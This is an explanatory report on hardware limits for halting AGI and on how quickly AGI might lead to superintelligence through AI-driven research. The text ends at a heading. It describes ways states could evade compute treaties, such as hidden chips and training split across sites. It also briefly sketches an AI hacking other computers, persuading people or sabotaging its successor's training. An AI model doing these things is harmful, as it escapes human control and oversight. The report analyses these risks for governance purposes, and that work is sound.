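| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) |

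Nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, so each proposed limit is partly a judgment about how much margin to leave. Scher and colleagues want a large margin. When Aguirre proposed a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in early 2025, it still allowed models at least ten times the size of GPT-4. The largest training runs of late 2026 have probably exceeded that limit.

The proposals with higher limits also include more supporting rules. Aguirre would require licenses starting at 10²⁵ FLOP and make developers strictly liable for harm done by the most dangerous systems. His proposal and that of Miotti and colleagues would both limit the speed of computation as well as the total. Under Miotti and colleagues' speed limit, a single site would need more than three years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP, so in practice the speed limit is often the stricter one.

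### How long would a limit last?

Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. That is a hundred times the limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed by the same factor every year, the time until the ability fits under a limit is:

years = log(compute needed today ÷ limit) ÷ log(yearly reduction factor)

If the compute needed to train a system with a given ability falls threefold each year, a system that first took 10²⁶ FLOP would take less than 10²⁴ FLOP after about 4.2 years. Someone could then train it without breaking the main limit.

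People who ignore the treaty would need a little longer. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their rated speed do about 2×10²³ FLOP in a year. With these chips, people could reach the ability after about 5.7 years, and they would not have to declare the chips to anyone.

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Time until one year on 16 H100s is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 years | 9.0 years |
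| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 5.7 years |
| 20-fold | 1.5 years | 2.1 years |

All three rates are plausible. The historical estimate for pretraining is threefold. In December 2025, MIRI expected a reduction of about 20-fold over the next year for developers catching up with others, with an 80% chance that it would be between twofold and 200-fold. A commenter on MIRI's post thought the data behind this estimate overstated the rate.

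The choice of limit matters less than the rate. Making the limit ten times stricter gains 2.1 years at the threefold rate but only about nine months at the 20-fold rate. Lowering it from 10²⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP, the full range in the table of proposals, gains about six years at the threefold rate and a little over two at the 20-fold rate.

The example may be too pessimistic. Some past algorithmic improvements seem to help large models much more than small ones, and a halt would probably slow further algorithmic progress because researchers need compute for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of AI time horizons, but it assumes that AI cannot drive rapid progress through better software alone, which is one of the main points in dispute.

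Developers can also make a model more capable without a larger training run, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses several ways to do so. A model can work on each problem for longer, learn from the outputs of a stronger model, or get further training, which usually takes less than 1% as much compute as the original training. The computer scientist Sara Hooker concludes that fixed compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

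The treaty deals with part of this by limiting further training. For a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, 1% of that compute would be 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the limit. But the treaty lets people run existing models for as long as they like. Hooker's criticism is strongest against a threshold that nobody updates or backs up with other rules.

### Chips that nobody declared

A country could also cheat without waiting for better algorithms. At 40% of their rated speed, 1,000 hidden H100s could do 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, and 10,000 could do 10²⁶ in less than ten months.

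Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could probably find a site with 10,000 H100 chips if nobody tried to hide it. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. In one test, a program that searches satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s has the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. If the owner tries to hide the chips, even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 could escape notice, though the larger ones would be hard to conceal.

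There could be enough hidden chips to matter during a halt on AGI development. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, but around a million chips may still be unaccounted for. If governments tracked all new chips, this hidden stock would gradually wear out, since AI chips usually last only a few years. The risk from hidden chips would therefore be highest early in a halt.

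Informants may be more useful than satellites here. Scher and colleagues would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and would require countries to let inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours. This plan has a large weakness, because the United States and China would both have to approve such an inspection, so either could block a search of its own territory and leave the other to rely on its spies.

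### Training spread across many sites

A developer could also divide a training run among many small clusters. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s would cost about $50 million. If they lost no speed by working together, they would do 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three weeks. Slow connections between sites would make the run take longer, but AI companies and smaller groups keep publishing ways to train with less communication.

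The treaty counts chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are, so splitting a large cluster across several sites would still be illegal. Inspectors would have to detect it, though. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the number of chips they may contain, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. Skilled cheats might disguise the transfers, and a lower chip limit would bring more small owners under surveillance. These measures would help for a while, but violations get harder to detect as training needs fewer chips and less communication between them.

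### Why restrict research as well?

Governments could respond to better algorithms by lowering the limits. Under Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty, the head of the technical body could lower them immediately, but the change would last only 30 days unless the United States and China agreed to keep it.

But the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall as fast as the compute needed for a dangerous model. If that compute fell threefold each year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about 0.6 of an H100 after three years. After five years, a single RTX 4090 gaming card would exceed the limit, and governments would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues aren't sure this is possible, and think it would be wrong in any case.

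They would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on decentralized training and better AI chips. The ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing such research. Work on specific uses, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, would remain legal.

A single discovery can also bring several years' worth of progress with little warning. By one estimate, the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. *The Closing Window* likewise concludes that governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

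#### Could governments enforce it?

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) looks at how governments could check that countries were obeying such a ban. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, so intelligence agencies could keep track of many of them. Researchers would also need a big cluster to test their ideas, because many that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Inspectors at these clusters would check for unfamiliar methods.

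The small experiments are a much harder problem. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett, also of MIRI, that examined the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had come up with around half of these innovations using less computing power than eight H100s provide. The treaty lets anyone own twice that many H100s without monitoring, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters this small.

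He lists 28 possible measures, from whistleblower rewards and interviews to sting operations and automatic checks of companies' code. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective against secret projects. A good model for the rewards is the US financial regulator's program, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

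Most researchers and investors obey the law, so a ban could be useful even if some people broke it. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would reduce the effort going into frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. If progress fell in proportion, then at 10% of the effort the 4.2 years in the example would become 42. This is probably too optimistic, since the most determined researchers would be the ones to continue, and a tenth of the effort could produce more than a tenth of the progress. Even so, a ban could keep a hardware limit effective for many more years.

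AI systems that can do research could undo much of this gain. Anyone with a capable enough model and some hidden chips could continue the work without recruiting experts who might reveal it. A ban that relies on watching people therefore gets weaker as AI does more of the research.

#### Scientific freedom and surveillance

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they point to precedents such as American nuclear law, which makes information about weapon design secret as soon as someone produces it. Whether this is constitutional is unsettled. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. AI research is also harder to restrict than nuclear weapons research, because companies and universities around the world already know how to build AI.

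It would also be hard to decide which research to ban, because researchers often can't predict what a result will be useful for. For example, a cheaper way to train a medical model might also make general-purpose models cheaper to train. The treaty's technical body would set the rules and could change them, so a scientist's field could become illegal. Scientists would probably also avoid some permitted research out of caution.

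Enforcement could be very intrusive. The measures Scher lists include monitoring software on researchers' work computers, full-time auditors in their offices, and secure workplaces where they could not bring their own phones. He warns that governments could misuse such powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. Whistleblower programs carry little of this risk, so a government that cares about civil liberties could start with those and avoid the most intrusive measures, though enforcement would be somewhat less reliable.

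Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence is the greater threat to freedom, because whoever controlled it might gain power that nobody could check. They also want research limits partly to avoid monitoring home computers. This is a good argument if the limits work, but if they fail, governments may end up monitoring both researchers and home computers.

### Brain-like learning

The most serious technical objection to hardware limits is that AGI may not need much hardware. If the estimates in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* are right, sixteen H100s could match the computation behind a human lifetime of learning, about 10²³ FLOP, in six months. An algorithm that learned as efficiently as the brain could therefore be trained on a cluster that the treaty leaves unmonitored. A limit low enough to prevent this would have to cover ordinary gaming computers.

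Scher and colleagues would guard against such a discovery by letting the technical body extend the research ban to brain-inspired AI and other approaches if they began to look dangerous. But they accept that a few researchers with common hardware might be able to develop such an approach, and inspectors are least likely to find groups like these.

Hardware limits could still help. Nobody has found a brain-like algorithm yet, while companies are already building ever more capable AI with huge training runs, which a limit would block. If Byrnes is right that language models will never become AGI, a limit would help much less, because it would block work that wasn't going to produce AGI anyway. It might even encourage researchers who could no longer use large clusters to look harder for methods that work on small ones.

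### Could a limit allow only unsafe AGI?

*The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, a forum post, argues that a hardware limit could make things worse. An AGI needs some minimum amount of hardware, and so does an *ethical* AGI, meaning one that can reliably choose actions that don't harm others. The minimum for an ethical AGI can't be lower, because an ethical AGI is still an AGI. It is probably higher, because someone could remove the parts of the smallest ethical AGI that work out whom an action would hurt, leaving a smaller system that is still an AGI.

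If governments set their limit between these two minimums, people could build only the unethical kind. Nobody knows either minimum, so governments could lower a limit to be safer and accidentally set it between the two.

One commenter replied that this makes no practical difference. They argued that if a limit is high enough to allow superintelligence, everyone dies anyway, because a randomly chosen superintelligence is very unlikely to be safe. The writer answered that if the chance of safety were even 10%, a limit in the gap would eliminate that chance.

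Another commenter objected that the hardware needed for an ethical AGI is not fixed. Nobody can build one now with any amount of hardware. If researchers learned more about how models work, they might reduce the requirement from, say, a thousand times the minimum for any AGI to twice that minimum, and a ban would give them time to do it. The writer had meant the minimum possible with any technology, which does not change, but agreed that the situation would be quite different once people knew how to build an ethical AGI.

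The argument also needs to account for how likely anyone is to build AGI, which the post mentions only in a note. Suppose that under a high limit there is an 80% chance that someone builds AGI, and a 10% chance that it is safe if they do. The chance of an unsafe AGI is then 72%. Under a lower limit that falls in the gap, any AGI would be unsafe, but if the chance of anyone building it dropped to 40%, the chance of an unsafe AGI would also be 40%.

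More generally, a limit in the gap increases the danger only if the share of AGI cases it prevents is smaller than the chance that AGI would have been safe without it. To be worthwhile, the limit has to prevent just over a tenth of cases if that chance is 10%, and more than nine-tenths if it is 90%. So the argument should worry people who think AGI would probably be safe, but most of them don't want a strict limit anyway.

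The post is right that strict limits could discourage safety work. Safety tests and monitoring use compute, and a developer close to a limit may be tempted to use all of its compute to make the model more capable. Scher and colleagues' treaty would let the technical body exempt safety evaluations from the training limits. That would help developers who work in the open, but not those who are hiding their chips.

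## Would AGI quickly lead to superintelligence?

Limits on hardware work best if more capable AI keeps needing more chips. An AGI could change that by doing AI research itself. If it improved its own software quickly enough, it might become a superintelligence within months on the chips its developer already had. It could instead take many years if further improvements soon became too hard to find.

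Published models leave open whether AGI would quickly lead to superintelligence. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) reluctantly put the chance of a self-accelerating takeoff at 30% to 60%, assuming that AI can do all AI research, the number of chips stays fixed and nobody intervenes.

### Sudden or gradual?

The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual task. He concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". But better designers do not guarantee faster progress if each new design is much harder to find than the last.

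Eliezer Yudkowsky popularized the term *recursive self-improvement* in the 2000s and expected the change to superintelligence to be sudden. He argued that human brains are not very different from those of chimpanzees, but only humans built a civilization, so a small advance in AI design might also make an enormous difference. LessWrong's *Intelligence explosion* describes a scenario in which a single AI first gets into other computers over the internet, which gives it more computing power.

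Paul Christiano argued in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will build one that is slightly worse, and many companies will already be using it. He expected the effects to show up in the economy first, with no single moment when everything changes. Even Christiano's slow takeoff would be very fast, so he and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about how much warning people would get.

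So far, AI has developed more as Christiano expected. Companies put coding agents to work while the agents still made many mistakes, and each generation took over a little more of the work. But progress could be gradual up to AGI and very fast afterward. And if Steven Byrnes is right that a simple new algorithm will replace language models, the change could still be as sudden as Yudkowsky expected.

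### How the loop works

Most current models of takeoff start from gradual change, and researchers use them to study whether it would speed up. The models contain a loop in which AI research done by AI produces better AI. The better AI amounts to a larger research workforce, which does the next round of research faster.

From the start, AGI could provide a far larger research workforce than those of leading AI companies, which employ thousands. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced around 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, about one working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million allowing for a tenfold error in either direction.

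This assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current models. Eth and Davidson point out that the first one might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thinking. In that case, even 10 million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand experts. That would still be a large addition to a company's research staff, and running costs would keep falling.

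Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes the feedback loop that improves only software from the loops that involve hardware. Software here means everything except the chips, including algorithms, training data and the tools built around a model. The software loop could be the fastest because a developer can use an improved model almost immediately, while better chips take years to design and manufacture.

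Eth and Davidson illustrate the software loop with a made-up example. One AGI writes one research paper a month, and the first two papers make AI twice as efficient. After two months, the same chips can run two AGIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AGIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four AGIs need four and a half months. Progress slows down even though the number of AGIs keeps growing.

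Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, which two AGIs can write in a month and a half. If each doubling keeps taking 1.5 times as much research as the last, progress keeps speeding up. It speeds up only if this factor is below two, because the workforce doubles each time.

### The simplest model

Economists summarize this with the *returns to research effort*, or *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. The simplest model has two assumptions:

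- A = Rʳ, where A is the level of AI software and R is all the research done so far
- R grows at a rate proportional to A, because better software means more AI researchers on the same chips

The first assumption implies that A's percentage growth rate is r times that of R. By the second, R's percentage growth rate is proportional to A ÷ R. Since R = A^(1/r), this gives:

growth rate of A ∝ A ÷ A^(1/r) = A^(1 − 1/r)

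If r is above 1, the exponent is positive, so better software leads to faster growth. If r is below 1, the exponent is negative and growth slows. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes one month.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Improvement after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | About 45-fold |
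| 1 | The same | About 4,000-fold |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times as long | Infinite after about 5 months |
| 3 | 0.63 times as long | Infinite after less than 3 months |

Nothing improves infinitely, so the model must stop being accurate at some point in the last two cases. A given set of chips can run only so many different programs, and the best of them sets a limit. As software gets closer to that limit, r has to fall. Eth and Davidson see no reason why the limit should be just above human level, since people are merely the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science.

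When Eth and Davidson wrote, they thought AI was improving very roughly 64-fold a year from better software and more computing power combined. So even in the first row, where progress slows, the first year after AGI could bring almost as much improvement as a normal year does now, without anyone adding chips. This depends on the one-month starting point, which they chose mostly for illustration.

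### Does research get harder too quickly?

In most fields, progress gets harder over time. Chan and colleagues note that researchers in agriculture, computer hardware and drug development have needed much more labor to keep up the same rate of progress, because people make the easiest discoveries first. Extra researchers also duplicate one another's work. It is unclear whether these diminishing returns are steep enough in AI to cancel out the gains from a growing workforce.

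The main evidence comes from a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. They estimated r by comparing how quickly AI software had become more efficient with how quickly research effort had grown, measuring effort by the number of people who published in a field. Their central estimates for three areas of AI research were between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate was 1.89 for language models, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21, and 1.26 for computer vision, with an interval of 0.73 to 2.09. The third area had the widest interval, from 0.38 to 2.71.

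Language models are the most relevant area, and the only one whose whole interval is above 1. Central estimates for other kinds of software vary a lot. Eth and Davidson report 0.8 for chess programs and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem.

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's results to calculate how quickly AI progress might speed up after full automation. Their model has two parameters, λ for how much extra researchers help and β for how quickly new improvements get harder to find. In this model, r equals λ ÷ β, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β).

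The average estimates are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so the exponent is 0.39 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Growth becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, about the current pace, nine doublings take around 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks. AI software would be about 500 times as efficient as at the start, compared with 14 times if the pace had stayed the same.

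The λ of 1.40 is strange because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers get in one another's way. With λ = 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. But millions of new AI researchers would probably complete even the first doubling in much less than 4.5 months. If it took one month, Chan and colleagues' values would give a tenfold speed-up in less than four months.

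A more serious problem is that the data come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from more chips. Gundlach and colleagues found, for example, that much of the algorithmic progress since 2012 depended on making models larger. If so, r would be lower with a fixed number of chips than it was in the past. Eth and Davidson lowered their best guess for r from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2 for reasons like this.

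The estimate could also be too low, because most studies cover only pretraining, not later training or better tools. They also treat smarter AI as equivalent to more AI, although a brilliant researcher may achieve things that no number of mediocre ones could. Diminishing returns alone probably would not prevent a fast takeoff, but the evidence is far too weak to rule out that they would.

### Would AI researchers run out of chips?

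Researchers mostly test their ideas by training models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Twenty million AI researchers sharing those chips would have far more ideas than they could test.

This matters a great deal if labor cannot replace compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested whether it can by fitting two models to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Labor seems able to replace compute quite well if the size of a useful experiment stays the same, but it hardly can if experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models. Chan and colleagues conclude that a takeoff driven by software alone would be impossible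 in the second case.

Nobody knows which model is closer to the truth, and past discoveries fit both. Small experiments are enough to show the Transformer's advantage, but not to find the right balance between model size and data.

Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to find ways around a shortage of chips. The researchers could learn from smaller experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth as much compute. They could also check each experiment for mistakes before running it, stop it as soon as the result was clear, and concentrate on methods that need little compute, such as better tools and instructions for existing models. More efficient software would reduce the compute needed for each experiment.

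That last reply fails if experiments have to grow along with the largest models. An improvement that makes training ten times as efficient also lets the developer train a model that is effectively ten times as large, so a test at that scale needs as much compute as before. The other workarounds are plausible, but nobody has shown that they would be enough. Of the four main obstacles to a fast takeoff, the need for compute looks the most likely to prevent one.

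### Tasks that AI can't do

People would still have to do any research task that AI couldn't. They could concentrate on those tasks, as they do in Kwa's model, but once they were all doing so, faster AI would help less and less.

Karthik Tadepalli of the research organization GovAI modeled this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. In this model, *capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much work it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of compute. Progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough:

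- Efficiency: growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort > 1
- Capability: rate at which the human-only share shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth rate of research effort) > 1

Here σ measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less work on another. At σ = 0, no such substitution is possible, and the human-only share has to shrink fastest.

Neither kind of improvement can replace the other. If AI only becomes more efficient, it does its own tasks faster and faster, but the tasks humans still do limit overall progress. More capable AI can take over some of those tasks, but without efficiency gains the same chips have to handle more work, so each task gets less computation.

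Efficiency is easier to measure. The computation needed for a given result has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while the staff of leading AI companies has grown almost as quickly. The ratio of these two rates is 1.07, just above the threshold.

There is no complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimated capability from METR's time horizons and the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests. If AI research tasks vary in length in the same way, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do. After subtracting the growth in time horizons that came from more compute, Tadepalli got a capability ratio of 3.45.

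Both figures are very uncertain. Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with different plausible inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of the runs. Efficiency had the lower ratio in 80% of them. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on which inputs count as plausible. The model leaves out compute for training and experiments, so it overstates the likelihood of a fast takeoff if that compute is scarce.

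Another weakness is the use of task length, because a long programming job may be easier to automate than a short decision about which research direction to pursue. If AI lacked good judgment about research, being able to complete longer tasks would not let it automate that decision.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a related way a takeoff could stall. AI may greatly improve one part of the software while another hardly changes. For example, if a program already gets 50% of the theoretical maximum out of its chips, AI can at most double its speed. Progress would then come in *growth spurts* that end when the easy parts have little room left to improve.

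However, progress can accelerate even if automation is incomplete. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Davidson and others in which AI automates research on both software and hardware. In this model, growth can still become explosive if automation advances quickly enough, even though people always have some tasks left to do.

### Training takes time

The largest training runs can take three months or more. If each generation of AI needs such a run before it can help build the next generation, millions of researchers may spend much of their time waiting.

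Developers could choose to make training runs shorter, though. If rapid progress made every model obsolete within weeks, they would have good reason to train faster and accept a smaller model. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs will fit into 20 months. At 75%, they fit into eight months. But a developer that uses an efficiency gain to shorten a run can't also use it to make a better model, so progress speeds up less. Davidson has estimated that retraining would make the period between full automation of AI research and strongly superhuman AI one to three times as long, so the delay may be short.

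The philosopher Toby Ord takes the passage of time more seriously. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that the usual models go wrong by treating improvement as continuous. AI improves in steps, and each trip around the feedback loop takes a certain *generation time*. In Ord's model, capability goes to infinity within a finite time only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total.
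2. The improvements add up to more than any limit.

For example, generation times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1, so infinitely many generations fit into one unit of time. But generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly, and their total grows without limit. If the loop always takes at least some minimum time, capability cannot become infinite by any date, however much each generation improves.

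Ord thinks there probably is such a minimum. AI can redesign the tools around a model in seconds, but a better training method takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines might take decades. Progress might therefore speed up as AI takes over from people, continue for a while at a fast but steady percentage rate, and then level off.

Ord's argument removes the infinities from the table above, but takeoff could still be fast in the ordinary sense. Suppose that each generation takes at least a month and is twice as capable as the last. At one generation a month, capability would grow by a factor of about 4,000 in a year, which could easily be enough to get from AGI to superintelligence.

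Nobody knows how much improvement that step would take. Intelligence has no agreed scale, so we can't convert "500 times as efficient" into a distance beyond the best human scientists. The models are better at showing when progress would accelerate than at predicting when it would reach superintelligence.

### A skeptical view

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer who is usually optimistic about technology, doubts that a fast takeoff is coming. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He points out that real research is harder than benchmarks, that each further advance takes exponentially more resources, and that AI companies may need better AI to maintain their current pace. In September, he saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

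Cunningham and colleagues also think the loop is currently too weak, but by much less. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. According to their model, progress can accelerate without more people or chips if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared, so the loop would need to be about 1.7 times as strong.

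The difference between 1.7 and 5–10 shows how much these calculations depend on poor data. More importantly, both figures cover a period when people still did much of the research. The loop should get stronger as AI takes over more of the work, and Cunningham and colleagues see evidence that this is happening. So Naam's figure is a good reason to doubt that a runaway process had already begun, but a much weaker reason to doubt that an AGI could start one.

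Two of the same economists, in a note for METR (2026), consider how an acceleration could fizzle out, including through shortages of data and compute. They do not find the evidence for any of these possibilities overwhelming, and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR's later estimate that Anthropic was progressing at twice its historical rate also weakens Naam's claim that nothing had sped up. Naam accepts that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

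Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published Naam's essay, doubts that the dispute matters much in practice. He expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike whether or not there is an intelligence explosion in 2027. He may be right about where AI is heading, but having fourteen years instead of one would make a big difference to anyone who wants to test or stop these systems.

### Fast software, slower world

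Rapid improvement in AI software might not produce superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only narrow capabilities. AI could become vastly better at making training more efficient while its ability to run a company or treat patients improved at the usual pace.

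One reason to expect this is that AI learns fastest where a computer can check its answers. An AI can change a training program, measure the result and try again, and a computer can also check much of its work in mathematics and coding. In biology, it may have to wait for an experiment with living cells. In areas without automatic checks, AI also depends more on text written by people, which may soon run short, so its progress there could lag.

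Some measures of AI would also fail to show the difference. Ord notes that a model's time horizon could become infinite if the model stopped making mistakes on the kinds of tasks METR tests. Such a model might still be worse than people at learning on the job or having original ideas.

Still, we shouldn't count on a neat separation. AI research is varied, and an AI that excelled at it might work out how to learn other skills from less data. Hacking, which is dangerous on its own, is also among the skills that developers can check automatically.

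Even a superintelligence would face delays in the physical world. Chan and colleagues mention the time it takes to run scientific experiments, set up supply chains for unusual materials and comply with regulation. A superintelligence could design a medicine in an afternoon and still need years to find out whether the medicine was safe.

Hardware has a feedback loop too, but a slower one. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a hypothetical chip that costs $2 an hour to run and does the work of a skilled employee. It might earn $20 or even $200 an hour, so investors would put trillions of dollars into making more. Those chips would run more AI workers, who would help speed up chip production. This loop could eventually be powerful, since Eth and Davidson report estimates of r for hardware of about 5 to 7, though they think these may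 be too high. But the loop can't speed up much until companies have built new factories.

Slow physical change would give people more time to adapt to lost jobs and new weapons. It would help less with loss of control, because an AI doesn't need factories to break into computers, persuade people or sabotage the training of its successor. Christiano defines takeoff by economic growth, which is a weakness because a superintelligence could exist inside one company before it visibly affected the economy.

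### Can governments allow AGI and still prevent superintelligence?

If takeoff takes many years, they probably can, because they would have time to notice problems and change course. Banning AGI itself would then mean giving up large benefits for a fairly small gain in safety.

If takeoff takes months, governments may not get to decide about superintelligence separately from AGI. Once a company let its AGI do AI research, superintelligence could follow before a government had found out and agreed on a response. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI progress had become ten times as fast, a legislature that took six months to act would face at least five years' worth of progress at today's pace. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* calls an intelligence explosion a "point of no return", because if humanity lost control then, it might never regain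 it.

Limits on hardware would not give governments much more time. In the same calculation, training becomes about 500 times as efficient in 17 months. A system that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train at the start would then take only 10²⁴, the limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty. Even if returns diminished and progress slowed, stopping the supply of new chips on the day AGI appeared might still leave about a year of rapid improvement.

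A government could instead allow AGI but forbid anyone to use it for AI research. This would preserve most of the benefits and stop the loop of AI improving AI. But the ban would be hard to enforce, because an AGI that writes ordinary software can also write training software, and inspectors would need to know what millions of copies were doing. If the weights leaked or a developer published them, anyone with enough chips could restart the loop.

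A fast takeoff isn't inevitable, because people would still have to decide to let AI build its successors, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* accepts that doing so could make humans more likely to lose control. But companies compete, and the first to automate its research could gain a lead that the others could never close. A ban that covers only superintelligence would therefore work only if takeoff were slow or there were a reliable way to keep AGI out of AI research.

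## Has AI already begun to speed up its own development?

AI is already speeding up AI research. At Anthropic, where outsiders have looked most closely, models have probably improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and AI is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued. This estimate comes from METR's investigation inside the company. It is very uncertain, and Anthropic withheld most of the evidence behind it. A doubled pace also doesn't mean that a fast takeoff has begun, because that would require progress to keep accelerating.

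### How much of the work does AI do?

The simplest measure is the share of a company's code that AI writes. In May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company approved and added to its production software. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic previewed its coding agent in February 2025, according to State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents*.

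Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In the METR note *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions the increase still implies that coding agents alone more than double what an individual researcher gets done.

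Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that the share of research work AI does with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This measure is more relevant to takeoff, since researchers who only set the direction can run many agents at once. But AI probably took over the easiest quarter of the work first, and the rest may be much harder to automate.

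AI also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In an earlier study of its staff, Anthropic found that 27% of the work they did with Claude was of this kind, including optional tools and exploratory projects. Some of it is useful, but counting it as if people would have done it by hand exaggerates the time saved.

Anthropic also has some evidence about Claude's research judgment. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment on whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. In another test, nine agents worked on an AI safety problem for 800 combined hours, costing about $18,000, and closed 97% of a gap in performance. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week. The agents were well suited to this problem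 because they had a number to improve, which many research problems don't provide.

OpenAI sees similar changes. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organization was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from agents for every day of human labor. Until June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. OpenAI says it now has an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

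The agents need a lot of help. People intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments each, but they also had many more chips than in 2025, so AI doesn't explain all of the increase.

### What METR found at Anthropic

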